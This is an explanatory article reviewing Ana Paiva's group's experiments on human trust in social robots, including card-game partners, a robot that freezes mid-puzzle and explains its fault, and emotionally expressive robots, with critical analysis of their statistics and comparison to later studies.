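# Ana Paiva on trust between people and social robots

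## Who is Ana Paiva, and how does her group measure trust in robots?

Ana Paiva is a professor of artificial intelligence at Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon. She works on social robots, which are built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or expression, and she and her colleagues have run experiments to test when people trust them. According to the Academia das Ciências de Lisboa's *Ana Paiva* profile, she took her doctorate at Lancaster University in 1996, on artificial intelligence in education, and in 2000 founded GAIPS, the Group on AI for People and Society, which she led for twenty years. In an interview with her department, Instituto Superior Técnico's *Inside DEI*, she says the group first worked with robots some years later, in LIREC, a European project on artificial companions that could keep up a long-term relationship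 with a person. She was Secretary of State for Science from 5 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, according to the Government of Portugal's *Ana Paiva* page. She then returned to the university, where she now works on responsible AI in science, health and education.

Most experiments on human-robot interaction pair one robot with one person, but Paiva has been interested in groups. Her curriculum vitae on Ciência Vitae lists her as principal investigator, from 2016 to 2019, of AMIGOS, a project on emotion and adaptation between a robot and several people at once. According to *AMIGOS*, the GAIPS page on the project, GAIPS moved to groups because systems that learn to perceive people from one-to-one encounters do not carry over well to groups. Paiva (2018) argued in *Ready Team Player One*, the abstract of a keynote at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, that robots in daily life should "partner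 with us socially and collaboratively" as well as carry out tasks. To do that, she wrote, they need to tell the members of a group apart, work out how one member's behaviour depends on another's, and understand roles. Her test cases were games in which a robot could be a partner, an opponent, a tutor or a peer. Team games also involve trust, since a player who cannot see a partner's cards has to count on the partner to play them well.

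### What the group means by trust

Researchers have used the word "trust" for a belief, a feeling, a willingness and an act. *Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust* (Correia, Guerra and colleagues, 2018), which Paiva co-wrote, uses a definition by Peter Hancock and collaborators at the University of Central Florida, in which a person trusts by relying on influential others not to take "actions prejudicial to" that person's well-being. So the person must have something to lose, and the other party must have some power over it. Correia and her co-authors then say more simply that a person can trust a robot if its actions support both its own intentions and the person's.

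That gloss shifts from the person to the robot. Whether a robot's actions support someone's intentions is a fact about the robot, and people can misjudge it in either direction. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a robot, while trustworthiness is how far the robot deserves that reliance, whatever anyone feels. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the robot's trustworthiness. One kind of mismatch is overtrust, where people rely on a robot more than its abilities or conduct warrant. A questionnaire given to the person measures trust but not trustworthiness, so a high score is a good sign only if the experimenters also know what the robot can do.

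Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled existing studies and sorted the influences on trust into three categories. Human factors include prior experience, attention and personality. Environmental factors include the task, the team and the culture. Robot factors are either performance, such as reliability and failure rate, or attributes, such as human likeness, personality and physical distance. In the experimental studies, performance had an average effect of d = 0.71, where d is the difference between two group means in standard deviations and 0.8 counts as large. The effect was 0.47 for both robot attributes and environmental factors, and almost exactly zero for human factors. In the correlational studies, performance again had the strongest association with trust (r = 0.34), while robot attributes had almost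 none (r = 0.03).

Paiva's group often cites this result as a reason to expect that a robot's competence will determine how much people trust it. But the evidence for it was thin in 2011. The 0.71 figure and the near-zero figure for human factors each rest on two studies, and Hancock and colleagues attributed the near-zero figure at least partly to a shortage of research. The meta-analysis therefore does not show that a person's history with robots makes no difference.

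The group usually uses the Human-Robot Trust Questionnaire, which Kristin Schaefer developed from the same three families in a 2013 doctoral thesis. It yields a score from 0 to 100%. A shorter, 14-item version focuses on what the robot can do. When Correia and colleagues used the short version in 2018, Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items of a scale agree with one another, was only 0.46. They dropped the two most inconsistent items, "dependable" and "predictable", and alpha rose to an acceptable 0.72. This is a standard fix, but many people would use those two words to describe what it means to trust a machine, and without them the score leans towards perceived ability.

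In other studies, the group uses "trust" for different measures. In its work on group-based emotions, such as pride in one's team, it measured "group trust" by asking people to rate, on a 7-point scale, the team they formed with the robot. The group has also looked at donations, which are behavior rather than self-report. The difference matters because Hancock and colleagues warned that people who say they would trust a robot do not always act accordingly.

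### Sueca with a robotic partner

Two robots recur in these experiments. NAO is a small humanoid, and EMYS ("EMotive headY System") is an expressive robotic head. In *Just follow the suit! Trust in Human-Robot Interactions during Card Game Playing*, Correia, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2016) had EMYS play cards. They chose Sueca, a Portuguese trick-taking game popular with older people, whose social isolation they hoped to reduce.

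Four people play Sueca in two teams of two, and each player has ten cards. Players must follow the suit of the first card in each trick if they can. The highest trump wins the trick, or the highest card of the leading suit if nobody played a trump, and the winning team collects the points on the cards. An ace is worth 11, a seven 10, a king 4, a jack 3 and a queen 2, which makes 120 points in the deck. A team needs 61 points to win the game and 91 for a double victory.

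*A Social Robot as a Card Game Player* (Correia, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues, 2017) explains how the robot, EMYS, chooses a card. EMYS generates several possible arrangements of the unseen cards that fit the play so far and estimates how each card in its own hand would fare in each of them. It then plays the card with the best total, within about two seconds, the time people took in a pilot study. The researchers based its conversation on four elderly men, whom they filmed over ten games at a care centre. The men encouraged their partners and used a competitive tone with their opponents, and EMYS does the same. When an opponent trumps a trick, for example, it looks at its partner and laments their bad luck.

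For the trust experiment, 60 people came to the laboratory in groups of three. A draw decided who would partner EMYS, and the other two partnered each other, so 20 people had a robot partner and 40 had a human one. The participants' average age was 24, and the older players for whom the researchers had designed the robot took no part. Everyone filled in the trust questionnaire before playing with EMYS and again after five games, and those with a human partner answered an adapted version. Some participants had met EMYS in earlier studies, and some of the human partners already knew each other, so Correia and colleagues also split the scores by familiarity.

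| Partner | Trust before | Trust after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar robot | 66.38% | 65.64% | −0.74 |
| Familiar robot | 61.39% | 70.37% | +8.98 |
| Unfamiliar person | 74.50% | 81.47% | +6.97 |
| Familiar person | 79.86% | 81.14% | +1.28 |

The lowest trust figure for human partners was above the highest for the robot. How trust changed also depended on the combination of partner and familiarity (F(1, 49) = 7.09, p = 0.010). Correia and colleagues suggest that trust in robots may need longer interactions to develop. Consistent with this, human strangers gained seven points of trust in each other over five games, while people new to EMYS gained none in the robot.

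But everyone in the experiment played five games, so nobody had a longer interaction. The experiment compared people with different past experience of robot studies, which the researchers did not assign at random. People who come back for a second robot study may well differ from newcomers, for instance by being more curious about robots, and such a difference could produce the same pattern even if trust did not grow slowly.

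The starting scores also fit poorly with the paper's interpretation. If contact with EMYS builds trust, the people who had met it before should have started higher than the newcomers, but they started five points lower. They finished almost five points higher, so about half of the difference in gains between the two groups comes from where they started. Perhaps the earlier meeting had lowered their expectations, and a robot that could play cards then exceeded them. Or perhaps a group that happened to score low the first time moved back towards the average the second time, as small groups tend to. Twenty people had EMYS as a partner, so an even split would put ten in each group, and one participant raising a rating by 30 points would then lift the group's mean by three. The paper gives neither the size of each group nor the spread of its trust scores, and the degrees of freedom in the test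 imply that only about 53 of the 60 participants were included in the analysis.

The significant result also depends on all four rows together, so it does not establish that the nine-point rise for the familiar robot would be significant on its own. More than a third of the contrast behind the result comes from the human pairs, among whom strangers gained more than acquaintances did.

Correia and colleagues also attribute people's trust to the robot's good play, but the experiment cannot show this because the robot's skill never varied. Participants also had no very clear view of that skill. EMYS and its partners won 12 of 20 sessions and drew one, and a fair coin tossed twenty times comes up heads at least twelve times about one time in four. Results in Sueca depend heavily on the cards dealt. In a simulation of 1,000 games that Correia and colleagues ran, two players following sensible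 rules beat two players who picked legal cards at random only 61.1% of the time. The robot's program is better than that test alone would suggest (a team of two copies won 63.7% of its games against the sensible players), but a partner would need many more than five games to notice. This supports the idea that trust in such a robot needs time, but for a different reason from the one Correia and colleagues give. Time would matter because it brings evidence of competence, and familiarity with the robot itself might add little.

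Participants trusted the robot less than a human partner, but enjoyment did not explain the gap. Their positive mood rose over the session, with no significant difference between those who had played with EMYS and those who had played with a person. The researchers also took the robot to a Sueca tournament in the Lisbon area, where 15 people played 13 games with it. When asked how well it had played, about 71% of those who answered chose "It always played well". The champions declined to play, and some told the researchers that they would not risk their reputation by losing to a robot, which suggests that they did not distrust its ability.

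The 2017 paper is more positive. Correia and colleagues report that trust rose from 70.5% to 75.0% after the games (p = 0.03), that the type of partner made no significant difference (p = 0.65), and that trust in the robot grew much as it did in human partners. Unlike the 2016 paper, this one leaves familiarity out of the analysis. The data are almost certainly the same, because both papers have 60 participants with the same mean age, standard deviation and numbers of men and women, and in both the robot's team wins 12 sessions out of 20 and draws one. The plain average of the four "before" scores from 2016 is also 70.5%, and the four "after" scores average 74.7%, close to the 75.0% reported in 2017.

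The claim of similar growth is correct but misleading. The average rise in trust is 4.1 points across the table's two robot rows and also across its two human rows, but each average combines a group whose trust did not change with one whose trust rose a lot. The groups whose trust rose were the people who knew their robot and the people who did not know their human partner. A non-significant difference in a sample with 20 robot partners would in any case be weak evidence that people come to trust robots and humans in the same way.

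The 2017 paper puts trust after the game at 81.5% for human partners and 77.2% for the robot, but the robot figure cannot be right. The 2016 scores for the two robot groups were 65.64% and 70.37%, and no average of those numbers reaches 77%. The 2017 paper's overall average of 75.0% is also lower than both of the averages it should combine. The 77.2% may be the mean for all participants, printed by mistake as the mean for the robot. If the 2016 scores are correct, people trusted a human partner 11 to 16 points more than a robot at the end of the session, rather than the four points implied by the 2017 figures.

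## What happens to trust when a robot fails, and does explaining the failure help?

The robot's skill stayed the same throughout the Sueca experiments. In a 2018 experiment on fault justification, Correia, Paiva and their colleagues made a NAO robot break down in the middle of a shared task, and tested whether people trusted it more afterwards if it explained what had gone wrong.

A recovery strategy is anything a robot says or does to limit the loss of trust after it fails. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists apologies, denials, explanations and promises as common strategies. In theory, an apology works by encouraging forgiveness, and an explanation works by giving the person information. Two earlier studies had found that recovery strategies help, but both were online surveys whose participants never met the robot. Correia and colleagues wanted to study people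 who had to deal with the failure themselves.

Correia and colleagues also had to choose a kind of failure. In their conference slides, they adopt a distinction by Manuel Giuliani and collaborators, who analysed videos of people dealing with robots that went wrong. A robot violates a social norm when it gives the wrong social signal or departs from the expected course of an encounter, for instance by saying something out of context. In a technical failure, it tries to do something but does not succeed. The 2018 experiment covers only a technical failure.

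### A robot that freezes during a puzzle

Tangram is a puzzle in which players fit seven flat shapes into an outline. Each participant sat alone in a room with a NAO robot and a touchscreen, and took turns with the robot placing pieces until they had made a square, a cat and a chair. The robot acted autonomously. It picked its pieces at random, gave hints when the participant got stuck, praised the participant's moves and celebrated each finished puzzle.

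Halfway through the chair puzzle, the robot began to announce its turn, stuttered on the word "my" and froze for 50 seconds, a length the researchers had tuned in a pilot. The game then continued from the same point for some participants and restarted for others, who had to do all three puzzles again. In both cases the robot either said "There was a failure in my speech module" and proposed to continue or restart, or it said nothing about the problem. A control group played with a robot that never failed.

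Correia and colleagues analysed 97 of the 107 participants, whose average age was 22. They left out four people with outlying trust scores, one who went to look for help after the freeze and so missed what the robot did next, and five who experienced an unplanned system breakdown. Everyone filled in the short Schaefer questionnaire before and after the game.

| Condition | People | Trust after the game |
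|---|---|---|
| No failure | 16 | 90.94% |
| Task continues, robot explains | 18 | 88.89% |
| Task continues, robot silent | 20 | 82.58% |
| Task restarts, robot explains | 21 | 81.43% |
| Task restarts, robot silent | 22 | 84.76% |

The failure lowered trust. The four groups that saw it had an average trust score of 84.28%, compared with 90.94% in the control group (p = 0.001, after adjusting for trust before the game). That gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, close to the average effect of robot performance in the 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. Trust was still fairly high for a robot that had just frozen for most of a minute.

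The explanation's effect depended on what happened after the failure. When the task continued, people trusted the robot that explained itself 6.3 points more than the silent one (p = 0.033). When the task restarted, they trusted it 3.3 points less, which could easily be chance (p = 0.473). This is called an interaction effect, because the effect of explaining changed with how serious the failure was. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.045). Explaining had no significant effect overall (p = 0.268), because the gain in one case and the slight loss in the other nearly cancelled out. Among all the people who saw a failure, those who heard the explanation trusted the robot only about one point more.

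Correia and colleagues think the explanation was too weak for the more severe failure. The restart erased progress that the participant and the robot had made together, and they cite a finding from social psychology that more severe harms call for more extensive apologies. Participants who had lost their work may have expected more than an explanation.

### How firm is the result?

This account holds only if the restart damaged trust more than the pause did, but people trusted the silent robot slightly more after a restart than after a pause. Participants did say that the restart had a greater impact on the task, but even this "more severe" failure was fairly mild, rated at 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.90 when the game continued.

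Another possible reading is that the restart gave people more evidence that the robot now worked. They did three whole puzzles with it before the second questionnaire, while people whose game continued had only half a puzzle left. The restart also took more effort, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. If good performance rebuilds trust by itself, trust in the silent robot had time to recover after a restart, so an explanation had less trust left to restore.

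*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this reading. In the study, 326 people watched online videos of a robot arm trying to put a bottle in the bin, and before each video they bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss. On a scale from −5 (sure of the coin) to +5 (sure of the robot), confidence fell by 3.4 points after the arm failed to grasp the bottle and by 2.5 after it froze for 15 seconds. The participants then watched two successful attempts, with no apology or explanation. By the end, 95% of them bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. The failure still had some effect, since people whose first video ended in failure finished at 3.88 and the others at 4.58. Betting on an arm in a video is very different from playing with a talking robot, but the result makes it hard to attribute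 the Tangram scores to words alone.

The evidence that explaining the failure restored trust when the game continued is also weaker than it looks. Correia and colleagues compared each failure group with the control group, and the group that heard an explanation and continued the game was the only one whose trust was not significantly lower (p = 0.403). In the slides they conclude that justification "can repair trust" after less severe failures. But a non-significant difference between groups of 16 and 18 people does not show that they trusted the robot equally. The published means and standard deviations are compatible with a remaining loss of about seven points, as large as the average loss from the failure itself. They also measured trust only once after the failure, so they could not observe it falling and then recovering.

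The paper also mentions no correction for running many tests. With the usual correction, neither the benefit of explaining the failure when the task continued (p = 0.033) nor the difference between the control group and the silent robot after a restart (p = 0.045) would remain significant. The comparisons between individual groups use trust scores from after the game without adjusting for trust beforehand, and the paper does not report the earlier scores. With about 20 people in each group, modest differences in trust before the game could have affected the results.

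Another problem is that the score leaves out "dependable" and "predictable", the qualities that a sudden freeze calls into question. It may therefore understate the damage to trust, and it cannot show whether an explanation makes people expect the robot to keep working.

It is also unclear whether the explanation helped because it gave a cause for the failure. Correia and colleagues concede that some participants may have heard it only as an acknowledgement of the problem, but they did not ask participants how they understood it. The experiment had no condition in which the robot admitted a problem without giving a cause. The explanation also told participants, who were alone in the room, that the game was still on. The stated cause, the acknowledgement or the news that the game was continuing could each account for the six points.

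### Later work on trust repair

When the Tangram game continued, explaining the failure raised trust by about three quarters of a standard deviation, but other experiments suggest that this estimate is too high. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared some form of repair with none. Apologies and explanations worked best, which is consistent with the 2018 result, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Small experiments that reach significance tend to overstate effects, and the Tangram experiment may have done so.

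The closest parallel to the Tangram experiment is *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust* (2019), in which Flook, Shrinah and colleagues had a robot guide people through assembling a toy car. When it erred, it either knocked parts off the table or gave a wrong instruction, and then either the robot or the experimenter acknowledged the error and helped to correct it. Among 100 participants, those who saw an error reported lower trust than those who did not (p = 0.03), as in the 2018 study. Whether the robot acknowledged the error made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.43). But the experimenter stepped in whenever the robot did not, so nobody faced an unexplained silence like the one in the Tangram game.

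The content of an explanation may matter as well. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, asked people to choose 60 times between sending a simulated hospital robot to deliver medicine and steering it themselves. The robot failed a quarter of its deliveries and followed each failure with one of four kinds of message. The researchers used people's choices to estimate how likely trust was to move between a "high" and a "low" state. The probability that high trust stayed high after a failure was 0.88 if the robot denied fault, 0.83 after a short explanation, 0.74 after a long explanation that said how staff were fixing the problem, and 0.67 after an apology with a promise. The probability that low trust recovered was 0.10 after the long explanation, 0.04 after an apology with a promise, and zero after a short explanation or a denial.

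NAO's sentence about its speech module was a short explanation, and these estimates fit the idea that a short explanation can protect trust that is still high but cannot rebuild lost trust. But the estimates come from only 16 people, with at most about 60 failures for each of the four kinds of message if all four were equally common. A successful delivery, at 0.21, did more to rebuild low trust than anything the robot said. Mangalindan and colleagues also warn designers against having a robot deny its own fault. According to *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial makes people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation does.

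An explanation seems to help more when the robot made an error than when it made a choice. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated military mission in which a partner led the participant into danger, then said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the faster route despite the risk. Explaining the error repaired people's view of the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while explaining the choice repaired only their view of its ability. This agrees with Correia and colleagues, who found that explaining a frozen speech module, which is also an error, helped when the game continued.

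In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game in which a robot teammate refused a call for help. The robot said either "I'm busy" or that it first had to help someone out of the building. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from about 8 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end it had recovered to 7.89 with the explanation but only 6.21 without it (p = 0.026). If explanations generally take time to work, the Tangram players who restarted should have benefited most, because they had the longest to think the explanation over, but they did not benefit at all. Webb and colleagues also used the Schaefer questionnaire, on which trust fell by 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without. They count this as further evidence that the explanation helped because only the larger drop was significant, but the two drops are nearly the same.

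### Apologies with a face, and failures that cost more

In their 2018 paper, Correia and colleagues suggested adding emotional content to a robot's recovery strategy. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (December 2025), using a four-legged robot on two construction tasks. Each of the 30 participants saw the robot succeed and show a glad face, then fail, show a sad face, apologise and ask for a second chance.

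When the robot was fetching bricks, trust fell from 76.5 after the success to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. When it was counting bricks, the recovery was 38%. But everyone received the apology, so there is no way to know how much trust would have recovered without it, or how much people raised their scores because a researcher gave them the same questionnaire straight after an apology.

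On individual items, ratings of the robot's warmth and communication recovered strongly, while ratings of its competence and consistency recovered only in part. "Predictable" was among the items that recovered less, and it is one of the two items missing from the Tangram score. After one failure, 90% of participants would have given the robot another chance, compared with 63% after two.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which proposes a system for detecting failures early, cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate. The online study *Robot Broken Promise?* found that trust fell further when a robot made a promise and broke it than when it only apologised. The Tangram robot failed only once, so the 2018 result doesn't show how people respond when a robot repeatedly blames its speech module.

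Few of these studies vary how serious the consequences of a failure are for the person, which was the most original part of the 2018 design. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to cross mild and severe errors with plain and humorous apologies. They expect humour to help after a mild error and to lose its advantage, or even backfire, after a severe one. This would be the same kind of interaction as in the Tangram study, but they have no results yet. Serious failures may also call for something other than words. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* examined apology, denial, explanation, silence and compensation and, as its title indicates, favours compensation. In the Tangram game, the robot could have compensated by putting the lost pieces back.

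### Laboratory failures and real ones

Flook and colleagues doubt that laboratory studies like these, including their own, can measure trust well. A mistake in assembling a toy causes annoyance at worst. Volunteers tend to like robots and may enjoy meeting one whatever it does. They may also really be rating their trust in the experimenter, who is unlikely to let a robot harm them. In a second study, Flook and colleagues measured how close 60 people would walk to a robot. People went closer to one that had just knocked things over than to one that had made no error, which a simple loss of trust does not easily explain. All of these doubts apply to the Tangram experiment, where the worst outcome was having to repeat three puzzles.

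Researchers disagree about which failures do the most harm. In the betting study by Violette and colleagues, picking up the wrong object hurt the robot's standing less than freezing or failing to grasp the bottle, although the overall difference between types of failure missed significance after correction (q = 0.068). Ayoub, Kerr and Villing reviewed research on social and service robots in *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* and concluded nearly the opposite, that errors of reasoning damage trust most. Flook and colleagues found no significant difference between a robot that knocked things over and one that mistook the experimenter's gender, an error closer to a social norm violation. A result about a robot that froze may therefore not apply to other kinds of error.

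Outside the laboratory, a robot also has to detect its own failure before it can explain it. Correia and colleagues acknowledge that detecting an error is "still tricky", and Ayoub and colleagues note that robots may need a person to point out the error. NAO had its explanation ready because the researchers had scripted the fault, but it had none for the five real breakdowns.

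## Does a robot that shows emotion win more trust?

Between 2016 and 2019, Paiva and her colleagues tested whether people's trust in a robot depends on how it talks to them, such as whether it reports a fault sadly or cheerfully, or makes small talk first. In *FIDES* (Paradeda, Hashemian and colleagues, 2017), a robot complained of a mechanical problem and asked for money to fix it. Paradeda and colleagues predicted that people would trust the robot more if it made small talk first, and also if it expressed sadness while telling its story. They also expected the robot's body to affect trust.

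### A robot that asks for money

The group ran the experiment first with EMYS, publishing the results in 2016, and then with NAO. Participants filled in Schaefer's trust questionnaire before meeting the robot and again at the end. With about half of them, EMYS began by asking a few general questions. It then explained that its left eye was faulty and that another robot would soon replace it, keeping either a sad or a joyful face during the story. Participants then said how much imaginary money they would donate. EMYS complained about amounts below €20 and thanked people for larger ones. NAO followed the same procedure but showed emotion through gestures.

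| Robot | People | Did trust scores differ between the four groups? | Did donations differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMYS | 42 | Yes (p = 0.015) | No (p = 0.334) |
| NAO | 40 | No (p = 0.193) | Yes (p = 0.032) |

Each of these tests compares all four groups at once. A low p-value indicates that at least one group differed from another, but not which groups differed or in which direction, so none of the four results confirms a prediction by itself.

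In the 2016 results, people who had chatted with the robot EMYS trusted it more than those who had not (64% against 50%), as the group had predicted. The sad face did not increase trust. Among people who had chatted with EMYS, the published averages imply that trust was about 64% with either face. Among those who had not, it was 43% with the sad face and about 56% with the joyful one, though this difference was not significant. The experiment was also a poor test of joy against sadness, because only one participant recognised the joyful face as joyful.

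Even the benefit of small talk may have come from EMYS thanking people just before they rated it. The people who had chatted with EMYS pledged €579 in total and the others €126, so more of those who chatted may have heard the thanks. The researchers warned that the robot's last words could have biased the answers.

With NAO, the small-talk groups scored lower than the groups without small talk, at 80.8% against 81.6%. Paradeda and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.048), but it is less than one percentage point and goes against their prediction. They also report that small talk made a difference when NAO was sad (p = 0.038), but this was one of four such comparisons, and they do not say which group scored higher. They still conclude that all three factors significantly influence trust.

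With each robot, either the questionnaire answers or the donations differed between groups, but not both, which suggests that they didn't both measure trust. Donations may reflect pity or generosity more than trust, since the robot needed the help and the donor risked only imaginary money.

Paradeda and colleagues also compared trust scores across the eight groups from both experiments and attributed the difference (p = 0.011) to embodiment, meaning a physical body present in the room. They count NAO as embodied and EMYS as not, although EMYS is a physical head and the people in the 2016 experiment sat in front of it. The comparison was therefore between a head and a small humanoid, which also differ in shape, face and way of showing emotion. Different people met each robot, and 17 of the 40 who met NAO were women, compared with 11 of the 42 who met EMYS. Because the four EMYS groups already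 differed from one another, a test across all eight groups could be significant even if people trusted the two robots equally.

The averages were about 57% for EMYS and 81% for NAO, so something probably made NAO easier to trust. To find out whether it was embodiment, researchers would need to compare a robot with an on-screen version of itself. The group had already built a virtual EMYS for this purpose in 2016.

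In 2019 the group added gender to the analysis and reported that an embodied robot telling a sad story with a sad face and gestures had more influence on women's trust. But the two earlier experiments together had only 28 women, or three or four for each combination of robot, emotion and small talk. If the 2019 finding comes from the same participants, one or two unusual ratings could have produced it.

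### Pride and shame on behalf of a team

The storytelling robots expressed emotions about their own misfortune. In *Group-based Emotions in Teams of Humans and Robots*, Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2018) designed a robot that uses a three-step model to express emotions on behalf of its team, much as a football fan feels proud or ashamed of a club.

The robot first decides whether it is acting as an individual or as a member of a group. If the situation involves groups, as a team game does, it picks the group it identifies with most. It then checks whether the player who caused the latest event belongs to that group. If so, the program replaces that player's name with the group's name and sets the robot's "self" to the group.

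The second step is appraisal, in which the robot judges the event. The rules come from OCC, a psychological theory that derives emotions from judgements about events and actions. A card counts as praiseworthy if it gains points for the robot's team and blameworthy if it loses them, in proportion to the number of points. If the player responsible matches the robot's "self", praise produces pride and blame produces shame. If not, praise produces admiration and blame produces reproach. An opponent's card produces joy or distress, depending on whether it helps the robot's team.

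Finally, the robot picks the strongest emotion and expresses it in speech, movement and posture.

Suppose the robot is player 1 and its partner, player 3, wastes a ten-point card on a trick that the opponents are winning. A robot that skips the first step holds player 3 responsible. Because player 3 is someone other than the robot, the result is reproach, and the robot might say "With that move, I cannot win." A robot that takes the first step replaces both player 3 and itself with "team 1", then applies the same appraisal rules. The responsible party and the "self" now match, so the result is shame, and the robot might say "We were not so good this time."

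Correia and colleagues tested the model with 48 university students, who played Sueca in 24 sessions. Two EMYS robots sat at each table, each with a randomly assigned human partner. One robot had group-based emotions and the other had individual emotions. After three games, the participants rated their robot and their team. Group identification is how strongly a person feels part of the team.

| Measure | Group-based emotions | Individual emotions |
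|---|---|---|
| Group trust (1–7) | 5.45 | 4.62 |
| Group identification (1–7) | 5.94 | 5.22 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.33 | 3.49 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 3.91 | 3.47 |
| Remarks per session: pride | 15 | 6 |
| Remarks per session: admiration | 0 | 7 |
| Remarks per session: shame | 4 | 2 |
| Remarks per session: reproach | 0 | 2 |
| Remarks per session: distress | 5 | 8 |

The differences in group trust (p < 0.01), group identification (p = 0.02) and likeability (p = 0.002) were significant, but the difference in perceived intelligence was not (p = 0.07). The difference in group trust was about 0.9 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the drop in trust when the Tangram robot froze, although the two experiments measured trust differently.

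Both robots chose their cards with the same program, so the extra trust cannot reflect better play. A robot's manner can therefore raise trust without any change in its ability, which matters for calibrating trust. Group trust also had no significant correlation with the points a team scored (r = 0.158, p = 0.28), but this is weaker evidence than the shared program, because luck affects the points so much and because a true correlation of 0.4 could still have produced this result with 48 people.

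### What did the Sueca players respond to?

Correia and colleagues acknowledge that the robots' different wording may have affected the result. They wrote about 100 remarks for each robot and varied the phrasing as well as the pronouns, so the robots would not seem to repeat each other. Three coders matched the remarks to the intended emotions with good agreement. This check shows that the emotions were recognisable, but it does not show that the two sets of remarks were equally warm or polite.

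A larger problem is that only the robot with individual emotions reproached its partner, about twice a session. It also took credit for its own good cards with remarks like "I played incredibly well!" People may simply have disliked a partner that boasted and blamed them. The other robot could not blame its partner, because its model treats every teammate's mistake as the team's. When it played a bad card itself, one of its remarks was an apology to its partner, which is a recovery strategy as well as an expression of shame. The robot with individual emotions instead said it was ashamed of its move.

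The individual robot praised its partner about seven times a session and the other robot never did, so the experiment did not simply compare a kind robot with an unkind one. But a rebuke can easily outweigh several compliments, and the experiment did not test a version of the individual robot that kept quiet about its partner's mistakes.

The players also heard both robots, so someone whose robot partner had just complained about a card could hear the other robot celebrating with its own partner. This contrast may have widened the gap in the ratings. The robot with group-based emotions also said "we" and "our performance" for half an hour before its partner rated how much they felt like a team, so its higher score for group identification may partly reflect that language. Group identification also correlated with likeability (r = 0.606), so some people may have given a robot they liked high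 ratings on every scale.

### Does a more likeable robot earn more trust?

*Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!* (Calvo-Barajas, Elgarf and colleagues, 2021), which Paiva co-wrote, reports a later experiment in which the robot's likeability rose but trust in it did not. Children aged seven to nine at two schools in Lisbon played an escape game with EMYS. Each child pretended to be locked in a spaceship with the robot and had to help it find the key. With some children, EMYS acted eager and excited about a gift they would win. With others, it acted cautious and frightened because the spaceship was about to explode. It made the same suggestions in both versions, and some were wrong.

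After exclusions, 61 children remained. They liked the frightened robot slightly more, at 4.93 against 4.66 out of 5 (p = 0.020), perhaps because it seemed vulnerable. But the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they would trust its advice, follow its suggestions or tell it their secrets. They also did not differ significantly in how often they followed its suggestions during the game (p = 0.179). Several children followed all of its suggestions, including the wrong ones.

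Across both groups, children who liked EMYS more also said they would trust its advice more (r = 0.54). But children did not trust the better-liked version more, so the correlation is weak evidence that making a robot more likeable would increase trust. Liking scores were close to the maximum in both groups, though, which left little room for a difference large enough to affect trust.

### When emotion lowers trust

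All the robots in these experiments showed emotion. The storytelling robots acted sad or joyful, the Sueca robots acted proud of themselves or of their team, and the children's robot acted excited or afraid. The experiments can therefore show which emotions people respond to better, but not whether an emotional robot earns more trust than a neutral one.

Becker, Rueda and colleagues (2023) made that comparison at the University of Hamburg in *The Emotional Dilemma*. Their result conflicts with the storytelling studies, which they cite. Participants played 16 rounds of a coin game with NICO, a humanoid robot. In each round, each player entrusted one to ten coins to the other, then decided whether to return or keep the coins they received. Returned coins doubled in value. NICO returned the coins in every round except the eighth. One version of the robot reacted to the participant's choices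 with happy or sad faces, gestures and exclamations such as "Hooray!" and "Owww", while the other stayed neutral.

People entrusted an average of 6.38 coins to the emotional robot and 6.88 to the neutral one (p = 0.015). They returned the emotional robot's coins 71% of the time, against 82% for the neutral robot (p = 0.001), and reported more anxiety with the emotional robot. Becker and colleagues suggest that human-like behaviour made the robot seem less predictable.

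The effect is less certain than the p-values indicate. The half-coin difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation, which would normally be far from significant with 41 participants. The p-values make sense only if the analysis treated all 656 decisions as independent, but a cautious player tends to be cautious in every round. Anxiety is also a doubtful explanation, since the more anxious participants did not entrust noticeably fewer coins (p = 0.858). NICO also rejoiced or complained about how the participant had treated it, so it resembled the less trusted robot in the Sueca experiment more than the one that spoke for its team.

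In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an expressive robot makes mistakes. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of them, and said the same things without moving to the rest. In each of three interactions, participants chatted with Pepper, chose an item to help them survive on a desert island and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for different choices, and the researchers counted how often participants changed their minds. In the third interaction, Pepper began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and give illogical reasons.

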